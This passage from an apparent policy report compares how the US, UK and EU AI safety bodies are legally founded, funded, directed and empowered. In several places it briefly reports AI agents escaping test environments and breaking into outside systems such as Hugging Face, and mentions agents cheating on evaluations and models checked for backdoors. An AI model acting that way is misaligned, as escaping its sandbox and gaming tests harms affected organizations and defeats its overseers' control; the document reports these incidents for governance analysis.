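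NIST's head has more standing in Washington than the director of a small centre, and may be better placed to defend the institute. But the institute also needs someone to negotiate access with developers, recruit specialists whom those developers would like to hire, and decide when a finding is solid enough to release. Someone running a whole agency can give these jobs only part of their time.

The institute published a fair amount until the summer of 2026. In early June, NIST's news page listed the DeepSeek evaluation, a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and a report based on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. By August, according to ABC News, Congress was asking why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

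The evidence does not settle why the reports stopped, and there are at least three possible explanations. First, the institute may have had nobody with the authority or the time to approve reports after its director left. Second, some of its work may have become classified, or moved closer to classified work, after the order of 2 June. Third, officials above the institute may have preferred not to publish results that could embarrass American companies. Only the third would mean that findings were being suppressed. The first would be a management problem that a new director could fix, and the second might be justified for some cyber results but would not explain why every report stopped.

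Congress never required the institute to publish, so members who ask about its silence cannot point to a broken rule. They can hold hearings or put conditions on funding, but the department can answer that publishing was always optional. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test vehicles and publish the data. Car buyers can compare the results. Businesses choosing an AI system had similar information, on a small scale, while the institute was still publishing.

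### How the institute has lasted

The institute has so far survived as an identifiable unit in the same agency through a complete change of party control, which is when American agencies are most likely to close. But it is only three years old, and the risk of closure tends to peak a few years after that.

The institute's mission has partly survived. In the spring of 2026 its staff were still doing their central work, testing models for capabilities that threaten security. By then Lutnick had changed the institute's stated purpose, and soon afterwards Trump gave the most sensitive part of the field to other agencies. Now that the institute has stopped publishing reports, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it still tests new American models as thoroughly as it tested DeepSeek's.

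The institute has a budget of $10 million a year, has lost staff and has no permanent director. OpenAI, one of the developers such an institute exists to test, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. A developer has little to lose from a competent federal tester that cannot block a release, and the tester's approval could reassure customers. The institute's legal basis cannot fully explain its lack of resources, because its British counterpart also began with a ministerial decision and has about eight times the money.

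No law makes the institute independent, although ABC News calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. Its director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president. Any of them can tell the institute to change its priorities or hold back a report, unless a general law on research or public records forbids it.

That chain of command may be getting shorter. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The account is credible but thinly sourced, and it does not establish which decisions the White House wants to see or whether anyone there has changed a finding.

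Critics fear that the White House will politicize judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons and soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The worry is more serious because the arrangement is informal. Congress could at least learn from a written order who supervises the institute and on what subjects, which it can't do when a request is passed on in conversation. A later director could also deny or revive such a request without leaving a trace.

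Others see an opportunity in closer contact with Trump's staff, which could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The institute is small and sits several levels below the president, and the order of June 2026 showed how easily the White House can design a testing programme without it. In September Trump asked leading AI companies to practise "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will check whether they do. The institute could do some of that checking if the White House wanted it to.

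Both readings could be true, which makes the arrangement hard to judge. The White House could give the institute a larger budget and a more important job, and also decide which of its results the public sees. The institute would gain capacity but lose independence. That might be acceptable to a president who wants private advice about a dangerous model, but it would be bad for everyone else who relies on the institute's results, including the companies and foreign governments that have to decide whether a model is safe to use.

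The White House's statement slightly supports a third possibility, that the institute matters less. When asked about the institute, the White House spoke of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science and technology advisers. Neither requires the institute to play a leading part. If the critics are wrong, the institute could show it most easily by publishing an evaluation that embarrasses a major American developer, but in early November it was still not publishing anything.

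## How NIST's founding statute shapes the institute inside it

The institute has no statute of its own, so when its staff sign an agreement with a developer or hire a biologist, they use powers that Congress gave to NIST. Most of those powers come from the *National Institute of Standards and Technology Act*, NIST's founding statute, which dates from 1901 and has been amended by Congress many times.

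An agency's founding statute can give a unit it does not mention legal authority for its work, a chain of command, and the means to hire people and sign contracts. NIST's statute did this for the AI institute, so Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo could open it in 2023 without asking Congress for any of these. Such a unit is also bound by the agency's limits. NIST has no power to make a company test or fix an AI model, so the institute has none either.

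### A mandate broad enough for two administrations

Congress founded NIST as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name and purposes in 1988. Those purposes, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, require NIST to "enhance the competitiveness of American industry" while remaining the country's lead laboratory for measurement. They mention public safety only at the end of a list of things that good measurement supports, after commerce, technological progress and product reliability.

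The same paragraph could therefore justify both Raimondo's institute for AI safety and Lutnick's institute for American innovation. If anything, its wording suits Lutnick's better, so a legal argument that he betrayed NIST's founding purpose in 2025 would be weak.

NIST's functions are just as broad, and evaluating a new AI model's hacking ability fits easily within them. According to the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, may develop methods for testing systems, advise government and industry on technical problems, and enter into contracts and cooperative research agreements. The director may also add activities similar to those Congress listed.

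Some of the institute's newer work fits the statute less well. Congress allows NIST to learn about technology in other countries by cooperating with foreign scientific institutions, but that does not describe downloading a Chinese model and searching it for backdoors very well. NIST's role in advising the government probably covers this work. NIST also assigns the institute to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which goes well beyond measurement. The closest statutory support is the Secretary's role, through NIST's director, as the president's principal adviser on standards policy. The loose fit matters little in practice because few people would have the grounds or the motive to sue over it.

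### What Congress has ordered NIST to do about AI

Congress dealt with AI directly in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The act provided for a White House office to coordinate federal AI work and gave tasks to several science agencies. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), it also added section 22A, on AI standards, to the NIST Act.

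In section 22A, Congress used "shall" for some tasks and "may" for others. The "shall" provisions require NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI, support guidelines for testing AI training data and applications for bias, and take part in developing technical standards. NIST's director must also work with other organizations to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and must update it periodically. NIST published this AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, months before the institute existed. Congress also ordered guidance on sharing data and on documenting data sets, both due by January 2022.

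The tasks closest to the institute's work are optional. The director may support research and voluntary standards on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including their ability to withstand attack, and on benchmarks and auditing. The director may also set up testbeds to look for conditions that make AI systems fail. Section 22A only permits these testbeds, although NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists them among the things Congress "directs" NIST to do.

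In section 22A, Congress did not tell NIST to test any particular company's model, before or after release. The institute's best-known work rests on the section's optional provisions and on NIST's general functions as a laboratory that began with weights and measures.

Section 22A also lets the director support "one or more institutes" to advance measurement science for AI, but these are research institutes, mostly at universities, that federal agencies fund under another part of the 2020 act, rather than parts of NIST. The act's part on the Department of Commerce has a section on an AI centre at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency. Congress therefore knew how to provide for an AI centre inside the department and did not do so at NIST, although few members can have been thinking about tests of frontier models in 2020.

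Congress went a little further in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It requires NIST's director to carry out the 2020 act, including by "expanding the Institute's capabilities, including scientific staff and research infrastructure", according to the text published by FindLaw. "The Institute" here means NIST as a whole. Congress didn't specify a number of staff or a deadline, so it would be hard to prove that a director had broken this duty, even in a year when the AI institute lost staff.

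Congress authorized $64 million for work under section 22A in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but authorized nothing for later years. NIST's duties still continue because Congress set no end date for them.

### Testing by consent

NIST writes standards, and others decide whether to follow them. Congress made the risk framework voluntary and barred NIST from using it to require particular technology products. But Gross (2025) reported in *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation* that companies often turn to NIST's guidelines for a common language because there are no federal rules for AI. If Congress later made one of these standards binding, it would probably have another agency enforce it.

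The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, whereas a company can adopt a NIST standard without contacting NIST. By early June 2026 the institute had made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated earlier agreements to match directives from the Secretary of Commerce. The institute's access therefore depends on the developer's goodwill and the Secretary's wishes, both of which can change.

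The institute needs no consent to test a model whose weights anyone can download, which may help explain why Chinese models appear so often in its recent public evaluations. After DeepSeek V4 Pro, it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Suppose the institute tested an American model before release and found that it gave real help in making a pathogen. Its staff could warn the developer, tell other agencies and perhaps publish the finding. They could not delay the release, require a second test after a fix, or fine the developer for ignoring them. If the developer lost money because of the warning, it could decline to submit its next model. An evaluator in this position has some reason to phrase findings gently, even if no politician asks it to.

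Companies can be more open with a tester that has no power to punish them. Congress has relied on this reasoning in cybersecurity. When companies share information with NIST for its work on protecting critical infrastructure, the NIST Act bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using that information to regulate them. This protection covers only that programme, so a developer that lets the institute test a model must rely on its agreement with the institute and on general law.

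### Measurement and pay

NIST also has a culture of measurement. People who calibrate instruments want to know whether another laboratory would get the same result, and AI evaluation needs more of this habit. The institute has written, for example, about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, where a high score means little unless someone checks how the agent got it.

The institute's evaluation reports stopped in the summer, but it has produced some guidance under its newest name. NIST lists a set of practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. That is a normal pace for a standards body, and outside comments usually improve a document that many organizations will use. However, developers now release new models every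 few months, so a test method can be out of date before NIST finishes consulting on it.

Congress has also not asked NIST to decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to release, which is a political judgement. NIST's scientists might find that a model raises novices' success rate at a risky laboratory task from 20% to 35%, but that measurement alone doesn't determine whether the model should be released.

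The institute's staff are also paid under NIST's rules. NIST has more freedom over pay than most agencies because Congress let it test its own personnel system under a 1980s law and extended the experiment indefinitely in 1996, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Since 2022, NIST has also had authority to hire up to 15 technical experts outside the ordinary pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary. But the U.S. Code provides those 15 positions for all of NIST, which also works on quantum physics and fire safety, and the authority expires in August 2027. Leading AI companies pay senior researchers far more than that maximum salary, so the institute has to attract them in other ways, such as by offering the chance to examine models from several rival developers.

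### If the Secretary closed the institute tomorrow

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce must give congressional committees 15 days' notice of a major reorganization of NIST, but only if it reassigns more than a quarter of NIST's employees. The institute is far too small for a reorganization of it alone to require notice.

The table shows what would happen to NIST's AI work if the institute closed.

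| Work | Would NIST still have to do it? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI Risk Management Framework up to date | Yes | Section 22A |
| Take part in developing technical standards for AI | Yes | Section 22A |
| Support guidelines for testing AI for bias | Yes | Section 22A |
| Consult people and organizations outside government | Yes | National AI Initiative Act |
| Research and testing on AI-enabled cybersecurity | Yes | CHIPS and Science Act |
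| Expand NIST's AI staff and research facilities | Yes, but with no target or date | CHIPS and Science Act |
| Research on AI safety, robustness and benchmarks; testbeds | No, but it may | Optional provisions of section 22A |
| Test American models for cyber, biological and chemical risks | No | General functions; agreements with developers |
| Check foreign models for backdoors | No | General functions |
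| Serve as industry's main point of contact for AI testing | No | The Secretary's June 2025 statement |

Without the institute, NIST could continue most of the work it would still have to do, because the institute does not lead that work. The Information Technology Laboratory, a separate part of NIST, maintains the risk framework. The duties the Department of Commerce founded the institute to perform would lapse.

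If the institute closed, nobody would have to perform its duties, but NIST's director could give the testing to one of the laboratories under the same general functions, and could probably keep the agreements with developers if there were staff to carry them out. NIST already does other evaluation work, such as the AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes as a source of exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. But a team that grades general performance does not necessarily know how to test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. The institute's specialists do, and many of them would probably take jobs in industry before NIST had decided where to put them.

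### Does a respected host protect the institute?

One argument for keeping the institute inside NIST is NIST's good reputation. NIST is more than a century old, companies use its guidelines voluntarily, and both parties have given it AI work. MacKenzie writes that its evaluation of frontier AI began under the first Trump administration, which gives Republicans a reason to see this work as partly their own. This slightly overstates NIST's early role, since Trump's 2019 order on AI required only a plan on technical standards from NIST. Still, the political point is sound and fits what happened in 2025, when a new administration attacked the institute's past but kept the institute.

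Congress did not fix NIST's internal structure in any detail, so whoever runs NIST can redirect the institute. An earlier director reorganized the agency's top management with the Department of Commerce's approval, hoping, according to NIST, to make it more stable when its leaders changed. A later director could reorganize the institute in the same way, and the Secretary of Commerce has already changed the terms of the institute's agreements with developers.

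The executive branch can redirect even work that Congress ordered. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). NIST is free to drop those subjects because Congress never required it to cover them, but it would need a new law to end its duty to define fairness and bias. The White House also recommended that the institute lead the evaluation of national security risks from frontier models. That recommendation was not binding, and eleven months later Trump gave the central role in classified cyber testing to other departments.

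NIST's director has some power to resist. Until 2007, the NIST Act also let the Secretary exercise NIST's functions through other officials. Congress then removed that wording, so the Secretary now has to work through the director. The Senate must confirm the director, but not the head of the AI institute. A director with a scientific reputation to lose could refuse to alter a finding and resign publicly. But the Act gives the director no fixed term, and a president who meets resistance can look for someone more willing.

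Because the institute is part of NIST, Congress also has a right to information about its work. NIST's director must keep one House committee and one Senate committee "fully and currently informed" about all of the agency's activities. The members who asked in August 2026 why the reports had stopped therefore had a right to know what the institute was doing. Congress could rely on this duty more than it has, though a committee controlled by the president's party may not want to.

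On balance, being part of NIST protects the institute's existence better than its mission. Closing a unit of a respected laboratory looks bad, but changing its priorities attracts little notice outside the field. NIST's reputation may even tempt a Secretary to seek favourable findings from the institute, because they carry more weight with NIST's name on them.

NIST's other AI work also makes the institute easier to close. NIST (2026) announced in August that it was joining the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up AI innovation, through centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. A Secretary who closed the institute could point to those centres, and to the new evaluation platform, as evidence that NIST was still committed to AI.

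### Arguments for moving it out of NIST

A separate bureau in the Department of Commerce would have a head who reported directly to the Secretary. Its managers would not have to compete with physicists and engineers for 15 well-paid posts. It could also hire for security work from the start, instead of adding that work to an agency that was built to help industry and publishes most of what it does. Separation might also benefit NIST, since foreign governments and companies accept its standards partly because they regard it as neutral, and a public fight over whether an American model is dangerous could damage that reputation.

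Moving the institute from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department would not give it power over developers, because only Congress can grant that. The move could also reduce the institute's authority. Congress gave NIST's functions to the Secretary acting through NIST's director, so a bureau outside NIST would need another legal basis for much of its testing and many of its research agreements. The Secretary could transfer the staff by order, but probably not the statutory functions they perform.

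The effects of moving the institute out of NIST would also depend on where it went. At the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy, its staff could work with secrets they rarely see at NIST, but they would publish less. In the White House, they would have the president's attention but less protection from the president's staff. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill to codify the institute, would keep it in NIST and let the Secretary of Commerce study changing its status within the department.

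The case for moving the institute out of NIST is strong only if Congress gives it its own functions and hiring powers. Otherwise, the institute would lose NIST's legal authority and reputation in exchange for a higher place in the Commerce Department, which the next Secretary could take away.

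## The UK institute: a ministerial creation and a promised statute

The American institute gets its legal authority from its host agency's statute. The British institute has no such host, but it has less need of one because British ministers have powers that don't come from an act of Parliament.

### What a minister can do without an act

A British minister acts for the Crown, which is legally a person and can therefore hire staff, sign contracts and rent offices like anyone else. Lawyers call these common-law powers. *The pre-emption of Parliament*, a 2013 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, lists them as one of three sources of ministers' authority. The others are statute and the royal prerogative, a set of old Crown powers that includes making treaties and defending the realm.

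The government's preferred statement of the common-law powers comes from 1945, when its chief legislative drafter, Sir Granville Ram, compared a minister with a corporation set up by statute. The corporation can do only what its act allows, whereas a minister can do anything the Crown can do unless an act prevents it. The Treasury later extended this into a "Ram doctrine", under which ministers can do whatever a private individual can do unless legislation limits them. The House of Lords Constitution Committee rejected the doctrine as inaccurate. Ministers, unlike individuals, must act rationally, and must also respect human rights, other people's existing rights and the rules on public money.

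Judges disagree about how far the powers go. In 2000 the Court of Appeal held that the Health Secretary could lawfully keep a list of people considered unsuitable to work with children, even though no act provided for one, because a private person could have kept the same list. Eight years later Lord Justice Carnwath followed that decision but doubted it. In his view, the power to sign contracts helps a government carry out a function but does not show that it may take on that function. Another judge in that later case distanced himself from these doubts. Ministers argue that Parliament could not possibly authorise every contract and appointment separately (Hansard, 2003).

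Even Carnwath would probably consider the institute lawful, because he accepted that the Crown can act for the public benefit and for governmental purposes. Finding out whether a technology endangers the public is such a purpose, and developers consent to the tests. Without an Act of Parliament, though, a minister can only ask a company for a model, because ordering the company to hand one over would interfere with its rights.

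The institute's lack of a statute is harder to reconcile with the rules on public spending. Parliament approves each department's spending every year, but in 1932 the Treasury reached an understanding, known as the "concordat", with the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine that spending. It says that a continuing function should normally have its own act, because a line in the annual vote gives MPs little chance to debate it. HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) restates the rule and its exceptions. Departments can pay routine costs such as salaries and rent from the annual vote alone. With the Treasury's consent, they can do the same for an initiative that lasts no more than two years or costs no more than £2.75 million a year.

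The institute is far too expensive for the exception for small projects and, at three years old, too old for the one for temporary projects. The easiest defence of its spending is that it is a team inside a department and its costs are largely wages, computing and contracts. A general statutory power to carry out research would also be enough, even if the act never mentioned AI. In any case, the concordat is enforced mainly through embarrassment. A department must disclose irregular spending in its accounts, and the committee can summon the department's most senior official to explain it.

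HM Treasury requires a department to have legislation in place before it creates a new public body. A minister could therefore open the institute as part of a department, but needed a bill to make it a separate organization.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the institute's predecessor, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce, in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. In November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and explained its purpose in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed by the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan. Such a paper records a minister's decision but binds nobody, and the next minister can replace it.

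Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 the new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. The announcement, reproduced by the trade body ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office. eWeek pointed out that the institute's stated aim in 2023 had been to examine all the risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation".

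Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had always concentrated on security. Kyle had still removed part of the published remit, though both men may have described the staff's daily work fairly. He told Parliament ten days later in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) and a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025), neither of which required a vote.

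In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister and broke up DSIT within days. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes technology policy as scattered across government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), Burnham moved the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The institute survived the breakup and ended up nearer the centre of power, but Burnham could have moved it somewhere obscure just as quickly.

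### The bill that did not come

Labour had intended to give the institute statutory status. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that DSIT was drafting a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the institute to become a regulator, says the government promised statutory status again in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Starmer's growth plan of January 2025.

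By that summer, ministers no longer repeated the promise. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for DSIT that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", but did not say whether the government planned to grant the powers. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October, when asked about binding regulatory functions.

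Under regulation at the point of use, for example, a medical regulator checks a diagnostic tool that hospitals buy, but nobody has to check the general model underneath. This is reasonable for most AI, but the promised bill concerned only the few most powerful models, so a minister could believe everything in these answers and still introduce it. The approach also has gaps. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators had a share of the problem and no single body coordinated them.

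The legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill either. On 20 May the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government had delivered 75% of its action plan, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

That summer, AI agents broke out of test environments and reached real computer systems, with one of the incidents happening at the institute itself. On 7 September, Narayan (2026) responded in *Artificial intelligence update* by announcing £115 million for biosecurity and for dealing with agent incidents. He also promised to consider stronger cybersecurity rules, with the institute supplying evidence, but did not offer legislation to put the institute on a statutory footing. The government would not support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though Figueiredo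 (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower security measures. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The government went further in October, when Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, "We will legislate wherever necessary," though he added that it would not rely on law alone. The government chose to legislate through an existing bill on the cyber defences of essential services, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled an amendment to that bill on 19 October, with secondary legislation and consultation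 to follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece hostile to the amendment, says it would create broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. If that is right, the amendment would provide much of what supporters wanted from an AI bill without changing the institute's status. The government would hold the powers and could choose the institute or somebody else to do the testing.

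In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models.

### What a statute would add, and what it might cost

The committee's main complaint is that voluntary cooperation guarantees very little. A developer can withhold a new model, keep quiet about an incident, or ignore the institute if they disagree about a model's safety. The arrangement has worked better than this suggests. Narayan told MPs in May that the institute was one of the few labs to have worked with all the leading companies before they released their models, including with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. A legal power would matter most if a company refused to cooperate.

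Even then, the access power would be hard to use. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and one that disliked the tests could release its model late in Britain, or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the EU. This is a real drawback, but the figures provide little evidence about the effect of an access power, since Britain had its 7% without one and the EU, with a whole act on AI, was only four percentage points higher.

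Access powers alone would not let the institute stop a release. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained that the institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The institute could not have blocked Grok whatever it had found. The committee rightly treats the lack of a power to halt a deployment as a separate gap.

An act could also protect the institute's remit. If Parliament had listed bias among the risks to be studied, Kyle would have needed a new law to drop it and had to defend the change in debate. The protection would depend on the drafting, since NIST's mandate was general enough to suit two opposed administrations. A duty to report would be simpler to draft. Parliament could require the institute to publish its findings, except those that would help an attacker, and to lay a report before both Houses each year.

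Publication is now a matter of choice. To its credit, the institute published its investigation of its own incident. In late November it wrote to Burnham, and the Prime Minister's Office released the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the next day. The release shows that the institute has some standing, but the office could have kept the letter private.

A good argument against a statute follows from Ram's comparison. As part of a department, the institute can take on any new task that the Crown may lawfully perform, whereas a statutory corporation could do only what its act allowed. Someone drafting that act in 2024 would have thought mainly about testing models before release, and might well have left out helping the government respond to runaway agents, which ministers now want the institute to do. A clause broad enough to avoid this problem would do less to protect the institute's remit.

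Narayan prefers to argue that laws achieve little without experts to apply them. In his October speech he compared the institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833, created because earlier laws on child labour had not been enforced. The comparison does little to support his argument, because the first four inspectors owed their posts, and their right to enter a mill, to an act of Parliament.

### Why it has lasted so far

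The institute has kept its funding and standing under three prime ministers from two parties. It has more than a hundred technical experts, a minister who attends cabinet, and several times the budget of its American counterpart.

Much of this is because the institute is useful to people in power. Ministers facing a model like Mythos, or a summer of escaped agents, need someone who can tell them what happened, and few other officials can. Labour had planned to strengthen the institute, so it never had a reason to treat it as a Conservative project. As in the United States, companies had little reason to lobby against a tester that had no power over them, and they got some benefit from the relationship. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, he announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose chief executive said the company would keep working closely with the institute.

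The same closeness is a risk to the institute's independence. The government seeks investment from companies that the institute tests. Since September, the institute's vice-chair has also been security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That second role may help the institute's findings reach Burnham quickly, but it may also make it awkward to publish findings that are unwelcome to him.

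The British case counts against a strong version of the view that a body's legal basis decides how durable it is. The British and American institutes began in much the same way, but the British one has grown in importance while the American one has shrunk and become less publicly active. Their legal origins cannot explain this difference, and political demand is a better explanation.

This evidence counts for much less against the weaker claim that a statute helps when a government no longer wants the body. No British government has yet wanted to abolish the institute, and a change of party is a poor test when both parties support it. A minister has seriously wanted to change only its remit, and because no statute set that remit, Kyle could change it with a speech.

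## The EU AI Office: a Commission decision and an act of legislation

A European commissioner could not change the AI Office's remit as easily as Kyle changed the British institute's. The office's most important task is enforcing the AI Act's rules on the most capable models, and only the European Parliament and the Council can amend those rules. The office itself has less legal protection, because it was created by a Commission decision.

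### What the two texts establish

The European Commission's decision of January 2024 has nine short articles and was signed by one commissioner, Thierry Breton. It establishes the office and lists its tasks, most of which prepare for what the decision calls the "forthcoming Regulation". The office was to develop benchmarks for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of work and be built into other companies' products. It was also to watch for unforeseen risks and encourage codes of practice.

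The Commission also gave the office, which polices the AI industry's largest companies, the task of promoting that industry. It told the office to support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and to contribute to the EU's competitiveness and economic growth.

The EU's legislators adopted the AI Act that June. They defined the AI Office in the Act rather than founding a new office by law or confirming the existing one. Article 3(47), which the EU AI Act's *Article 64* page quotes, defines the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of contributing to AI supervision and governance, as provided for in the January 2024 decision. It adds that references to the AI Office in the Act mean the Commission.

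Article 64 does little more to establish the office. It requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise in AI "through the AI Office" and member states to make the office's work easier.

Article 88 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*) gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission".

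If "the AI Office" means the Commission, Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust the work to itself. The clause on powers of organisation supports this reading, since it leaves the Commission free to decide which of its officials do what.

If the Commission repealed its decision and divided the staff among other directorates, even a case already under way against a developer could continue, because the Commission was already the enforcer. The Act's definition of the AI Office would then refer to a decision no longer in force, which would be untidy, but the Commission would lose no authority.

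A lawyer for the European Parliament could object that this reading leaves Article 64 and the second half of Article 88 without effect, and courts dislike interpretations that make a provision pointless. Since July 2026, Article 64 has also required that the office receive adequate resources, which presupposes that the office exists. The Commission probably has to keep some identifiable unit for this work, and the Parliament or the Council could take it to the EU's Court of Justice if it did not. But even if the Court accepted the objection, that would not protect the office's present size, leadership or place in the hierarchy.

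The Commission can therefore replace the office's head, reorganize its units, move it to another directorate-general and reassign its staff without outside approval. It can also drop tasks that appear only in its own decision, such as promoting innovation. It cannot, however, transfer supervision of general-purpose models to national authorities or excuse developers from their duties under the Act.

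The Commission can, however, choose to make very little use of its powers. Under the Act, the Commission "may" request information and the AI Office "may" evaluate a model. A Commission that wanted to avoid trouble with developers could rarely do either, and it would be hard to prove in court that it had broken the law. Legislation protects the office's mission well against reorganization, but much less well against leaders who are reluctant to use its powers.

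### The powers over developers

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents such providers, describes the supervision during that year as very cooperative. In practice, the office was then in much the same position as the American and British institutes.

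The enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that Articles 91, 92 and 93 were meant to work as a sequence of increasingly strong measures. Article 101 covers fines.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission may do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from a provider | Requests to more than 30 providers |
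| 92 | Evaluate a model, if necessary through independent experts | None announced |
| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The American and British institutes lack the office's power to evaluate models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the Commission can request access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. The office must first consult the AI Board, where member states' governments are represented. It can evaluate a model when the provider's documents do not settle whether the provider is complying, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

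The Commission acquired these powers just after an incident of the kind they were meant to address. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the office to be more active.

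The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler notes that the document, titled "Simple request for information", was more complex than its title suggested. Providers whose models pose a systemic risk had to answer extra questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, and that some concerned safety and others copyright and transparency. The copyright requests focused particularly on companies that had stayed away from the office's earlier voluntary talks.

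On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further in public than the office had in its letters. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Regnier added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Anthropic's model had gained access to three outside organizations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the office acted after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. In the same situation, a British minister could only have asked the companies for more documents.

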